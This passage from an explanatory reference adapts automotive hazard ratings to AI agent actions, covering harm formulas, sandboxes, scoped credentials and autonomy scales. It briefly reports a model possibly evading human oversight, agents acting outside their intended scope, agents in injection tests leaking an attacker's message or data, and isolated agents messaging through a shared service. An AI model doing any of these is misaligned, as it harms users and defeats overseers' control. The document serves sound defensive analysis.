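- **Transferability** is the car's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a minimal risk condition before the fault causes harm. It runs from T0, where the backup takes over seamlessly, to T3, where there is no workable backup.
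- **Predictability** is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do, in time to respond. It runs from P0 to P3, and lower is again better. Unexplained hard braking counts against a car, but braking for a pedestrian does not.

The two classes combine into a single controllability class:

*C* = min(3, *T* + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. If a driverless car's backup can reliably bring it to the shoulder (T1) and its movements are usually easy to anticipate (P1), the result is C1. If the same car behaves erratically (P3), the result is C3, because a good backup does not help a surprised driver behind it.

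Shinde and colleagues also compare what the backup is designed to do with what it can do in a particular place. If a car is designed to stop on the shoulder, but the shoulder is blocked and it can only stop in its lane, its transferability falls from T1 to T2. The maker then has to qualify its claim, test further or restrict where the car drives. This gives engineers a way to record and check Bryant Walker Smith's distinction between expected and attainable stopping places.

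The proposal would distinguish driverless cars from one another again, but it is untested. Shinde and colleagues describe the formula as illustrative, and engineers would have to set the class boundaries separately for each kind of vehicle and situation. The new rating would supplement the official one, and makers could not use it to justify a lower ASIL.

Part of this works for an agent. If the company holds outgoing email for 30 seconds while a separate program checks the recipients, that program can stop the customer file before it leaves, much as a backup system can take over before a crash. Without the delay, the checking program would have no time to act.

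Predictability applies less well to agents. A pedestrian can see a car slowing down and decide whether to cross, but the 4,000 customers can't see the agent choosing a mailing list. Most would learn of the mistake long after it was too late to prevent it, though they may still be able to limit the damage, for example by watching for fraud.

No controllability rating would change the leaked file's grade, because Shinde and colleagues deliberately keep the rule that an S0 hazard needs only ordinary quality management, however hard it is to control. The rule spares car engineers from doing safety work on faults that cannot hurt anyone, but it also means a company could remove the agent's 30-second delay and recipient check without changing the file's grade.

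## What would severity, exposure and controllability ratings for agent actions look like?

Reviewers have already tried the three automotive ratings on an AI system. Google DeepMind had written a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a model it believed could not scheme, meaning work secretly against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind did not analyze how critical the hazard was, so the reviewers estimated it themselves. They rated severity high because DeepMind's stated concern was severe harm. Exposure could also be high if Google used the model in products like Search and Android. Controllability was uncertain because the model might get around human oversight.

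Such answers help a reviewer decide how much evidence to demand, but a company deciding whether its agent's refunds need more protection than its emails would require more detailed ratings. Several groups have proposed some.

### A formula for expected harm

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt they would then lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. Their formula is

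expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

Severity given harm is the size of the damage times (1 − *ψ*), where *ψ* is the chance of detecting the damage in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. The blast radius is the number of records, accounts or dollars the action can reach, including any that an attacker could reach through permissions the agent normally leaves unused.

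If each step of a task has the same chance *h* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

With *h* = 0.001, this probability is 9.5% for a task of 100 steps and 18.1% for one of 200. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling *T* raises the probability "super-linearly" when *h* is small, but in their formula it multiplies the probability by 1 + (1 − *h*)ᵀ, which is always less than 2 and here is about 1.9. The factor is below 2 because a longer task is more likely to contain two or more harmful actions, and the formula counts such a task only once. The expected number of harmful actions, *hT*, exactly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. The risk could grow faster than the task's length only if *h* rose during the task, for example because the agent built on its own mistakes. That may well happen, but the formula holds *h* constant.

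Suppose the subscription company's agent takes 100 steps, and a harmful action would cost each of 4,000 customers $30. If the company detects 80% of such errors in time and can repair half of those, *ψ* is 0.4 and the remaining damage is $18 per customer. The expected harm is 0.095 × $18 × 4,000, or about $6,900 per task. For 200 steps it is about $13,100.

Multiplying averages like this works only if the three factors are independent, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that an attack changes all of them together, making harmful actions more likely, hiding them from detection and extending their reach. In their simulation of a customer service agent, the product of the averages was $838 per session, while the true average loss was $1,775. Attacks affected 3% of sessions but caused 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the simulation shows that multiplying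 averages can underestimate harm, but not by how much in practice.

They also doubt that one number can represent all the harm. They argue that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars, so they treat harm as a list of separate quantities, such as money lost, data exposed and rules broken.

### Tiers, levels and separate impacts

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* sorts whole agents into three tiers instead of calculating expected harm. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single score of 3, or the highest of five autonomy levels, puts the agent in Tier 3 (high risk). An unsupervised agent is therefore high risk even if it only sorts holiday photographs. Otherwise, an agent whose highest score is 2 is in Tier 2, and one that scores 1 on every dimension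 is normally in Tier 1.

ARC also averages the twelve scores and counts 1.5 or more as medium risk. Under the published rules, this average never changes an agent's tier, because it can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2, which already puts the agent in Tier 2. The highest score therefore determines the tier. This is mostly deliberate, since ARC's designers don't want many harmless properties to offset a dangerous one, but it makes the tiers coarse. Of the seven example types of agent, four are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. A system that only advises people but reads regulated data is in the same tier as agents that run business processes by themselves.

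The example scores also give physical agents, such as driverless cars, a blast radius of 3, but give self-directed software agents only 2. ARC reserves a 3 for harm that is "enterprise-wide or public-facing", which fits cars because they drive on public streets. But this puts a crash that injures two strangers in the same class as a leak that affects a million people.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades single actions on seven levels, L0 to L6, in tests where an attacker tries to misdirect an agent. A reversible action that affects only the user is L2, and an irreversible one is L3. An action that affects someone else is L4, and one that gives someone new access is L5. In one test, removing the email tool cut the attacker's success rate from 40% to zero. One agent had still passed on the attacker's message through a calendar invitation, a leak that showed up in the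 levels but not in the success rate. But an email to one stranger and an email to 40,000 are both L4, and both rank above permanently deleting all the user's own files, which is L3.

The automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), offers a different model. It covers adverse consequences for road users, including vehicle owners. Engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact of each consequence separately as negligible, moderate, major or severe, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains. They take the safety rating from ISO 26262. The standard sets no weights between the four categories and lets engineers add more categories, according to *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

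Rating each category separately makes very different harms visible. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) rates an attack on a car's brakes as severe for safety and negligible for privacy. It rates an attack that exposes personal data as severe for privacy but moderate for finance and operations. The leaked customer file, which ISO 26262 would class as S0, could therefore get the highest privacy rating.

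Engineers then combine the impact with the feasibility of the attack to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the example matrix reproduced in *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), a severe impact scores from 2 to 5 depending on feasibility, and a negligible one always scores 1. The feasibility rating does not suit an agent's honest mistakes, because it measures how much effort an attacker needs, and a mistake has no attacker. Engineers would have to rate how often the mistake happens instead.

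### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below combines parts of these proposals. It is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has tested it.

**Severity** has three parts, which stay separate:

- *Harm per affected party* is minor (a nuisance or a small loss), moderate (a real loss of money, time or privacy) or serious (an injury, financial ruin or the loss of control over essential systems).
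- *Number of parties* is a count or a range, with no upper class.
- *Recoverability* uses the five classes of Waghmare and Sufi, from R0 for no effect to R4 for an irreversible one.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents' awareness of risk, similarly separates the intensity of harm from its scale. Leaked login details have the same intensity whether they go to one person or a thousand, but the scale differs. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) grades scale in four steps, from the user alone to other organizations. A count is more informative than steps when one is available.

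**Exposure** is the expected number of faulty runs per day, or the fault rate multiplied by the number of daily runs. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 runs appears about five times a day at 50,000 runs a day. At 100 runs a day, it appears about once in 100 days, so a single business may never notice a fault that its software supplier sees daily. The average can mislead if faults share a cause and occur together, as they would if a whole fleet of robotaxis stalled at once.

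**Controllability** compares two times:

margin = time until the effect is final ÷ time needed to notice and intervene

An effect is final once intervention can no longer prevent it. A margin of 10 or more is rated C1, a margin from 1 up to 10 is C2, and a margin below 1 is C3. An action that nobody is watching is also C3, unless something stops it automatically.

### Three actions

Suppose a supplier runs the same agent for thousands of businesses, and each of the three tasks below goes wrong once in 10,000 runs. The figures are invented, except for the time strangers take to find an exposed key.

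**Editing a file under version control.** The agent makes 50,000 edits a day, and five are wrong. A typical bad edit delays five programmers by a few minutes each. Automatic tests flag it and somebody reverses it within 30 minutes, well before the next day's release. The margin is 24 hours divided by half an hour, or 48.

The edit is rated R1 (restorable) if no outsider has used the changed file and undoing the edit would not erase a colleague's later work. The rating would be worse if the file held the company's refund rules and the edit took effect immediately, because banks might pay out money before the tests finished.

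**Sending a wrong attachment to 40,000 customers.** A spreadsheet column is misaligned by one row, so the agent sends every customer somebody else's invoice. Each invoice shows a stranger one customer's name, address and purchases, which is a moderate harm to each of 40,000 people. Nobody can take the emails back, so this is R4. The last email leaves after ten minutes, and the first complaint reaches an employee after 30, for a margin of 0.3. The agent does 1,000 such mailings a day across all the businesses, so one goes wrong every ten days.

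**Publishing a live cloud key.** The agent saves code to public repositories 10,000 times a day, and once a day the code contains a working key to a business's cloud account. This could seriously harm the business, and may also harm its customers if the key gives access to their records. In the Codatus experiment, outsiders began reading newly public repositories after about six minutes. If the business needs 30 minutes to notice and revoke the key, the margin is 0.2. The disclosure is R4.

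| Action | Harm per party | Parties | Recoverability | Faults | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Minor | 5 | R1 | 5 a day | 48 (C1) |
| Wrong invoices | Moderate | 40,000 | R4 | 1 in 10 days | 0.3 (C3) |
| Public key | Serious | 1 business, perhaps all its customers | R4 | 1 a day | 0.2 (C3) |

On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, the same actions would be about L2, L4 and L5. The single level is easier to use, but it doesn't show that the mildest error is also by far the most frequent.

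Three safeguards could be added. The email system holds each message for 15 minutes, and an employee spends five of those minutes checking a sample. A recipient cap stops the agent after 100 messages until the employee confirms that those messages were right. Cloud keys expire after five minutes.

| Action | Harm per party | Parties | Recoverability | Faults | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | Minor | 5 | R1 | 5 a day | 48 (C1) |
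| Wrong invoices | Moderate | 100 | R4 | 1 in 10 days | 3 (C2) |
| Public key | Serious | 1 business, perhaps all its customers | R4 | 1 a day | 1.2 (C2) |

The agent makes as many mistakes as before, and those that get through are just as irreversible, but they affect far fewer people. Without safeguards, the wrong invoices affect an average of 4,000 customers a day across all the businesses. The cap accounts for most of the improvement, lowering the average to 10 even if the employee misses every error before the first batch goes out. If the employee catches four out of five, the average is 2.

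However, the cap depends on the kind of mistake. If the agent attached one file listing all 40,000 customers, stopping after 100 emails would still leave 100 strangers with everyone's details, so the number of affected parties would stay at 40,000.

The key's improved rating is fragile. A stranger who arrives after four minutes could use the last minute to create an account that still works after the key expires. If keys lasted 15 minutes instead of five, the margin would be 6/15 = 0.4, and the action would be C3 again.

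### Why the scheme has no total score

ISO 26262 lets engineers find an ASIL by adding three ratings. Doing the same for agents is a problem because the classes have an order but no fixed distances between them. Suppose one hazard scores 3 for severity and 1 for frequency, and another scores 2 for each. Both total 4. If somebody relabels the top severity class as 10, the first total rises to 11 and the second stays at 4, although neither hazard has changed.

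In the car standard, adding the ratings only reproduces a table, and the people who wrote that table could judge whether each entry was sensible. There is no agreed table for agents.

Adding scores can also let harmless features outweigh dangerous ones. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a simple agent score that adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data and 5 for each tool that makes irreversible changes. Ten read-only tools therefore count as much as one that wires money. The paper replaces this sum with a capped one.

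The scheme above multiplies only real quantities, such as faults per day and people per fault, so it can't be used to judge whether moderate harm to 40,000 people is worse than serious harm to one business. Nagaraj and Lee write that a fixed exchange rate between different kinds of harm "hides a value judgement inside a constant". Still, a supplier with one engineer to spare has to fix one of the two problems first, and so makes that judgment anyway. It is better for the supplier to write down its reason, so that customers and regulators can dispute it.

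### Disasters in the top class

A top class of "severe", like S3 in ISO 26262, groups together harms of different scale. EVITA, an older automotive method, tries to avoid this by raising the class when an attack affects several vehicles. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists its financial classes: losses of about €10, €100 and €1,000 are classes 1, 2 and 3, and small losses to multiple vehicles are class 2. An attack that costs a million car owners €10 each therefore ranks below one that costs a single owner €1,000.

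An open-ended count removes that problem, but the scheme still assigns the same harm to every party. Most people whose invoice is misdirected will only be annoyed, but one may have a violent former partner among the company's customers. Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues, in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, deal with such mixtures by counting the cases in each ISO 26262 severity class. One of their results for connected vehicles has two cases in S3, four in S2 and one in S1. They developed the method because ISO/SAE 21434 ratings focus on the individual vehicle and leave out effects on the wider road network.

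For the invoices, such a list might have 1 serious case, 200 moderate cases and 39,799 minor ones. This form of the rating is the most informative but also the hardest to fill in, because the company doesn't know which customers are in danger.

### Would two people give the same rating?

ARC's designers name subjectivity as a main limitation, and their own examples illustrate it. They define transaction agents as able to carry out financial actions, and their rubric gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. But their example transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises. A 3 would move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The profile is only illustrative, but if they can produce this mismatch with their own rubric, a busy compliance officer can too.

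Some studies find much better agreement. Owiredu-Ashley had three language models grade 188 recorded episodes without seeing the reference answers. The models' agreement with each other was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and each matched the reference level in 86% to 97% of cases. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark on physical hazards, two models rated severity from 1 to 10, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. When people compared 30 pairs of hazards, they agreed with the models' order 93% of the time.

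These were easier tasks than rating a real company's agent. All of Owiredu-Ashley's episodes came from one simulated office, and half contained no harmful effect. The two hazards in each *CAPSafe* pair always came from different severity levels, so people never had to separate two similar hazards. Raters seem to agree on which of two clearly different harms is worse, but they seem to agree less often on facts that depend on how a company has set up its tools, as in Waghmare and Sufi's review.

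Counts and times should therefore help raters agree. Two employees who disagree about whether a misdirected invoice is a minor or moderate harm can still look up the recipient limit and how long a key stays valid.

Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. When an agent leaked data and then deleted the original, the correct level was L6, which covers chains of escalating actions. All three models rated every such chain L4 because they graded the leak and didn't account for what the deletion added. The scheme above could lead to the same error because it rates one action at a time, so raters would also have to rate whole tasks.

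### When nobody knows the reach in advance

Shi and colleagues conclude from their proof about unpredictable agents that nobody can quantify an agent's risk before it runs. They propose deciding whether to allow each action at the time it comes up, by dividing the system's trust in the agent's information and intentions by the risk of the action. The agent acts if the ratio is high and asks a person if it is in between, and the system refuses the action if the ratio is low.

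Calculating that ratio still requires estimating how destructive the action could be. But the proof is about predicting what an agent will do, and rating the harm an action could do doesn't require that prediction. An engineer who can't predict whether the agent will send the wrong invoices can still see in the settings that it can send at most 100.

The rater can only guess how many parties an action will affect beyond its direct recipients. The rater can enter a range, with the parties affected directly as the minimum and everything they could reach through existing connections as the maximum. Rating by the maximum is cautious, but it may put nearly every tool that sends email at the top of the scale, so the rating wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Rating by the minimum would miss the rare cases that spread widely, which may account for most of the harm.

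The range is often narrower than it first appears. The number of customers at risk from the published key depends on which records it opens, and the business can check that before any agent leaks the key.

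## Can an agent's harm be bounded by design?

Physics fixes how much energy a car carries at a given speed, but engineers can choose the settings that determine an agent's reach. Suppose the subscription company puts an agent on a computer with no network connection, gives it a copy of last year's sales figures and no credentials, and has one employee read its report. At worst, the agent corrupts the copy, wastes some electricity and misleads that employee. A car can do more harm than that at walking pace. The agent's limits stay the same however independently it works.

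Harm spreads from an agent through connections that people have given it and can withhold. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a read-only system with nearly full autonomy as workable even under strict compliance rules, because it cannot alter records. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) make the stronger claim that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run without approval prompts because its sandbox "guarantees bounded damage".

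If the company's engineers sealed off its usual agent, the agent couldn't repair the checkout page or refund anyone. They need limits that keep some connections open.

### Five limits and the routes they close

A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which a program can use only certain files and connections. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the restriction, so it applies regardless of the model's output. Codex runs with network access off by default and can usually change only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with network access could leak any secret keys it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

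Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what the agent can do in the systems it can reach. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, meaning that a program gets only the access its work requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends this principle to individual tool calls, including the recipient and the amount. A credential for the refund task could permit one refund of at most $30 to each of 100 listed accounts and expire at five o'clock.

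Companies rarely give employees such precise permissions, because nobody has time to reissue them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the job. If the software creates only the credentials the task needs, even a very capable agent has no others to misuse.

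Caps limit spending and recipients, delays give a person or program time to catch a mistake, and copies saved before each change protect the company's own data. Jarmak argues that no credential available to the agent should let it delete or overwrite those copies, or shorten how long the company keeps them.

| Limit | Route it closes or narrows | Nearest limit on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without network access | Messages, and calls to other systems with stored keys | A fenced test track |
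| Narrow, short-lived credentials | One permission that covers several systems | A permit for certain roads on one day |
| Caps on money and recipients | Mass messages and repeated payments | A speed limiter |
| Delay before an effect is final | Mistakes that somebody can catch in time | None |
| Saved copy before a change | Loss of the company's own data | None |

An agent's harm is easier to limit than a car's in two respects. A company can hold an agent's action for 15 minutes while an employee checks it, and can restore damaged data from a copy, but it cannot delay a collision or undo a pedestrian's injuries in the same way.

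### Comparison with an operational design domain

These limits resemble an operational design domain, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending that concept from vehicles to AI systems in general. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, have drafted a detailed version for banks. A bank would claim that a particular agent works reliably within four boundaries:

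- an autonomy tier, adapted partly from the driving levels
- an operational design domain, which covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure
- lists of permitted and prohibited kinds of action
- a "control envelope" of safeguards, such as spending caps, expiring credentials and rollback

Hsu and colleagues use four boundaries because agents can take many more kinds of action than a vehicle carrying passengers. An operational design domain limits an agent's harm less than it limits a vehicle's, so most of the containment has to come from the action lists and the control envelope.

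Shuttles and agents differ more when a limit fails. Physics still limits the harm a shuttle can do outside its permitted area, but there is no similar physical limit on an agent whose sandbox fails. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment contains. Engineers therefore need several layers of protection that fail independently, and Hsu and colleagues propose testing all the layers together because none is sufficient alone.

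An agent's limits can also change without anyone intending it. A routine update may give an agent a new tool or a credential with wider access, whereas a car's mass does not suddenly increase. Hsu and colleagues write that a bounded deployment can become unbounded "without any explicit institutional decision".

### What the Bounded Agents result proves

Another problem is that access could widen each time an agent hands work to a sub-agent. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proves that this cannot happen under certain conditions.

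Muruaga gives every resource, such as a database or the ability to send external email, a score from 0 to 1 for how much harm its use could do. Each agent *i* in a chain has a set of permitted resources *P*ᵢ, a limit *L*ᵢ and an amount already used *U*ᵢ. Its maximum reach *B*ᵢ is the set of permitted resources whose scores fit within what remains:

*B*ᵢ = { *r* in *P*ᵢ : score(*r*) ≤ *L*ᵢ − *U*ᵢ }

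The theorem states that a sub-agent's maximum reach is always contained in that of the agent that delegated to it:

*B*ᵢ ⊆ *B*ᵢ₋₁

The proof is short. The sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, and its limit is no higher. Everything the parent has already used also counts against the sub-agent's limit, so the sub-agent starts with no more left than its parent had. Any resource that fits within what the sub-agent has left therefore also fits within what the parent had left.

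For example, a main agent with a limit of 1 might be allowed to edit calendars (score 0.14), edit shared documents (0.40) and send external email (0.78). After one calendar edit it has 0.86 left, which is enough to send an email. It then delegates to a sub-agent with the same permissions. Muruaga's suggested default cuts the limit by 30% at each handover, so the sub-agent has 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.56 left, which is enough to edit a shared document but not to send an email.

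The guarantee holds only if software outside the model calculates the permissions, keeps the running total and blocks any action that exceeds the permissions. Every action must pass through that software. If an agent finds a spare password on its computer and uses it directly, the software can't count or block the resulting actions.

The scores must also be accurate for the result to apply to actual harm. The proof requires only that the scores stay the same throughout the chain, so if an engineer mistakenly gave external email a score of 0.1, the sub-agent could send it and the theorem would still be true. Muruaga's example scores also give external email a single value, whether it goes to one person or 40,000.

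The bound is also relative to the main agent's permissions, so if the main agent can email every customer, a sub-agent may too. The theorem bounds each sub-agent by the agents above it, but does not bound the total across sub-agents working in parallel. If the main agent may email 4,000 people and creates 50 sub-agents with the same cap, the sub-agents could together send 200,000 emails without any of them exceeding its parent's cap.

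To prevent this, the parent has to divide its budget, for example into 50 shares of 80 emails. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if the sub-agents' budgets and the parent's own use together never exceed the parent's budget, total use stays within the original budget however often agents retry. Software can check the division before any agent starts.

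Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent when messages get lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinator is allowed two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B pays. A also sends its payment, but the reply never arrives, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its allowance. B spends that allowance too, and then A's payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments instead of two. Zhu and Wang's remedy is to count an uncertain payment as spent until the payment system confirms what happened. If it never does, that part of the budget stays unusable.

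### Where the bounds leak

All these limits apply only to what the agent does directly. A cap of 100 recipients can be enforced exactly, but any recipient can forward the message.

A permitted connection can also carry data it should not. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI allows its own Codex agents to contact expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This is much tighter than open internet access, but an allowed site can still receive data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which favors fixed technical limits over permission prompts, revised some designs after failures involving permitted outbound connections.

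An agent may be allowed to use a system that has more access than it does. The subscription company could deny the agent credentials for its live servers, but its deployment service has those credentials and installs any code that passes the tests. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes such pipelines as a way for agents to gain privileges. Jarmak similarly warns that an agent that cannot delete backups may still be able to edit an access policy or retrieve an administrator's token. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that a sandbox protects completely only if every relevant effect passes through it. A shared package service left a gap of this kind in 2026, when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages through it.

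Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Reading a confidential file is often fine, and so is emailing a customer, but together they can cause a leak. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden combinations and checks each action against everything the agents have done in the session. On a public set of 544 simulated data thefts, the system blocked all of them when the list was complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded.

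A list like this suits some jobs better than others. The subscription company's agent has to read customer records and then email those customers, so whoever sets the task must exempt that pair, and the rule then no longer stops the agent from attaching the wrong file. The history also resets between sessions, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next.

An agent can cause some kinds of harm with a single permitted action. In the same set of tests, 60.4% of 510 attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because each used an action the agent was allowed to take. Preventing them requires checking the details of the action, such as the amount of a payment.

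### What tighter limits cost

Muruaga also measured how much useful work the limits prevented. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did simulated office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks while someone tried to misdirect them. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, task success fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. The loss varied widely. Success in banking fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals, while success in travel did not fall when approvals were available.

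In return, the limits prevented a good deal of harm. In a separate test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen action directly, as if the model had fully obeyed. No data theft succeeded, and the success rate of destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. A bank might accept that tradeoff, but a company whose agent only tidies meeting notes might not. All the tasks were synthetic, so the results can't be used to predict the drawbacks or benefits in a real office.

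Limits that are too tight can also cause mistakes. Jarmak cites one organization's account of a year of running agents, in which narrow permissions left the agents working from incomplete information. Jarmak recommends giving an agent broad permission to read but limited permission to write. An agent investigating a failed release could then see the logs and settings without being able to change them, though it could still leak anything it can read.

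Delays and approvals also have drawbacks. A 15-minute hold matters little for an apology email but makes a password-reset email nearly useless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging such systems by how often they refuse legitimate work and how much they burden users, as well as by how many attacks they stop.

### How widely companies use these limits

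*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie an agent's permissions to its current task instead of granting a lasting set. Only 32.7% of 202 IT and security leaders surveyed reported doing this, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have too much access. Another 38.1% gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* adds that 65% reported an agent acting outside its intended scope.

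ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports another survey, in which 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than necessary, and 43% of organizations ran agents on shared accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance collected its 228 responses in January 2026. Security vendors have an interest in both surveys. Aembit paid for this one and helped write the questions, and Cequence executives have promoted the other. The exact percentages deserve caution, but the gap between confidence and practice in the first survey is too large for wording alone to explain.

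Product documentation also suggests that only some agents are sandboxed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented sandboxing or virtual machines for 9 of 30 agents, though some of the other 21 may have had undocumented ones. Users can also remove a product's limits, and OpenAI calls the Codex setting that does this "danger-full-access".

Many developers try to restrict their agents by listing commands the agents must not run, but such a list blocks only the commands someone thought to include. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) found these lists for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 24,453 GitHub repositories.

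Other developers write their rules as plain instructions. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, identified 870 security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4–16% had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. For example, a developer can block the command that publishes a software package, but no built-in setting recognizes every secret that an agent might save in a file. A list of allowed websites blocks nothing until the developer also turns on a stricter setting. Yan measured whether a control existed, so the share of rules that developers enforced with one may be lower, though some teams may have written their own checks.

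### What a test can establish

A company can test most of these limits directly. Jarmak recommends checking both that permitted actions work and that forbidden ones fail. The subscription company would first attempt a refund with the agent's everyday credential and confirm that the payment system refuses it. It would then use the temporary refund credential to confirm that a $30 refund to a listed account works, while a $300 refund or one to an unlisted account fails. The payment system, rather than the model, must refuse each forbidden refund.

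Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for a bank's claims about an agent. At the first level, the bank only describes its settings. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment. At the third, an independent assessor runs those tests. Limits that depend on people need testing too, so Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but incorrect proposal to see whether they catch it.

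The results apply only to the configuration tested. A new kind of action, a changed model or a missing safeguard can void the claim, and the bank must then test again. Agents built on a shared platform also inherit its faults, so Hsu and colleagues propose that the platform have its own claim. If the platform's claim fails, the claims of all the agents that depend on it fail too.

With such tests, the subscription company could credibly claim that its agent can pay out at most $3,000 and email at most 100 people before an employee checks its work. The payment limit would cap almost all of the direct loss, but the email limit would not contain a leak of the whole customer list. To bound that harm, the company would have to deny the agent access to the list, but then the agent could not find the customers it needs to refund.

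## Should an autonomy scale for agents include severity?

A company that has tested its agent's limits still needs a short way to describe the agent to customers, insurers and regulators, and the usual proposal is an autonomy level. The level can leave out severity without misleading anyone, as long as nobody judges risk by the level alone.

Two imaginary agents show how the existing scales handle severity. Both run on the same model and finish their tasks without asking for approval. One works in a sandbox with copied files and no network connection. The other can send email from a company's accounts and change the live servers and databases that customers use. A mistake by the first agent wastes some computing time, while a mistake by the second could affect every customer.

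### How existing scales rate the two agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their six grades of autonomy, A.0 to A.5, by how much an agent depends on whoever it works for. None of the definitions mentions severity. Both agents would be A.5, or both A.4 if somebody takes over when they misbehave.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not intend these autonomy grades to measure harm. They use a separate matrix to grade an agent's *efficacy*, its ability to affect its environment, from E.0 to E.5. An agent that can only observe is E.0, and one with constrained control of a simulated environment is E.1. The grade rises by one for each step in control, from constrained to intermediate to comprehensive, and by one for each step from a simulated environment to a mediated one to a physical one. Comprehensive control of a physical environment is therefore E.5.

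An agent in a mediated environment affects the world only through people, for example by advising them. An agent in a physical environment, such as a Waymo car, acts on objects directly. The Waymo car is rated E.4.

The second agent doesn't fit any of the three environments exactly, because it changes servers without a human in between but doesn't handle objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools as mainly mediated and rate it E.3, so E.3 or E.4 seems right for the second agent. A sandboxed agent with few powers would be E.1, but one with full control of its sandbox would be E.3, and could get the same rating as an agent that can email every customer. The matrix also gives E.0 to any agent that only observes, although an agent can leak data just by fetching a web page. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix initial guidance and suggest that accounting for speed,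 scale and reversibility could improve it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At Level 1, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At Level 4, the user only approves consequential actions and solves problems the agent can't. At Level 5, the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch, so both test agents are Level 5.

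Feng and colleagues deliberately treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, where it works and what tools it has (its *agency*). In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that it could be justified in a sandbox.

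*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes a third scale, meant for deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm. It is modeled on British law on automated vehicles, which moves liability from the person in the car to the maker once the car drives itself. Users would bear most of the liability for agents at low levels, and developers would bear more at Level 5. Interface combines three questions in one level: how general the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and whether it works in a closed system or an open environment.

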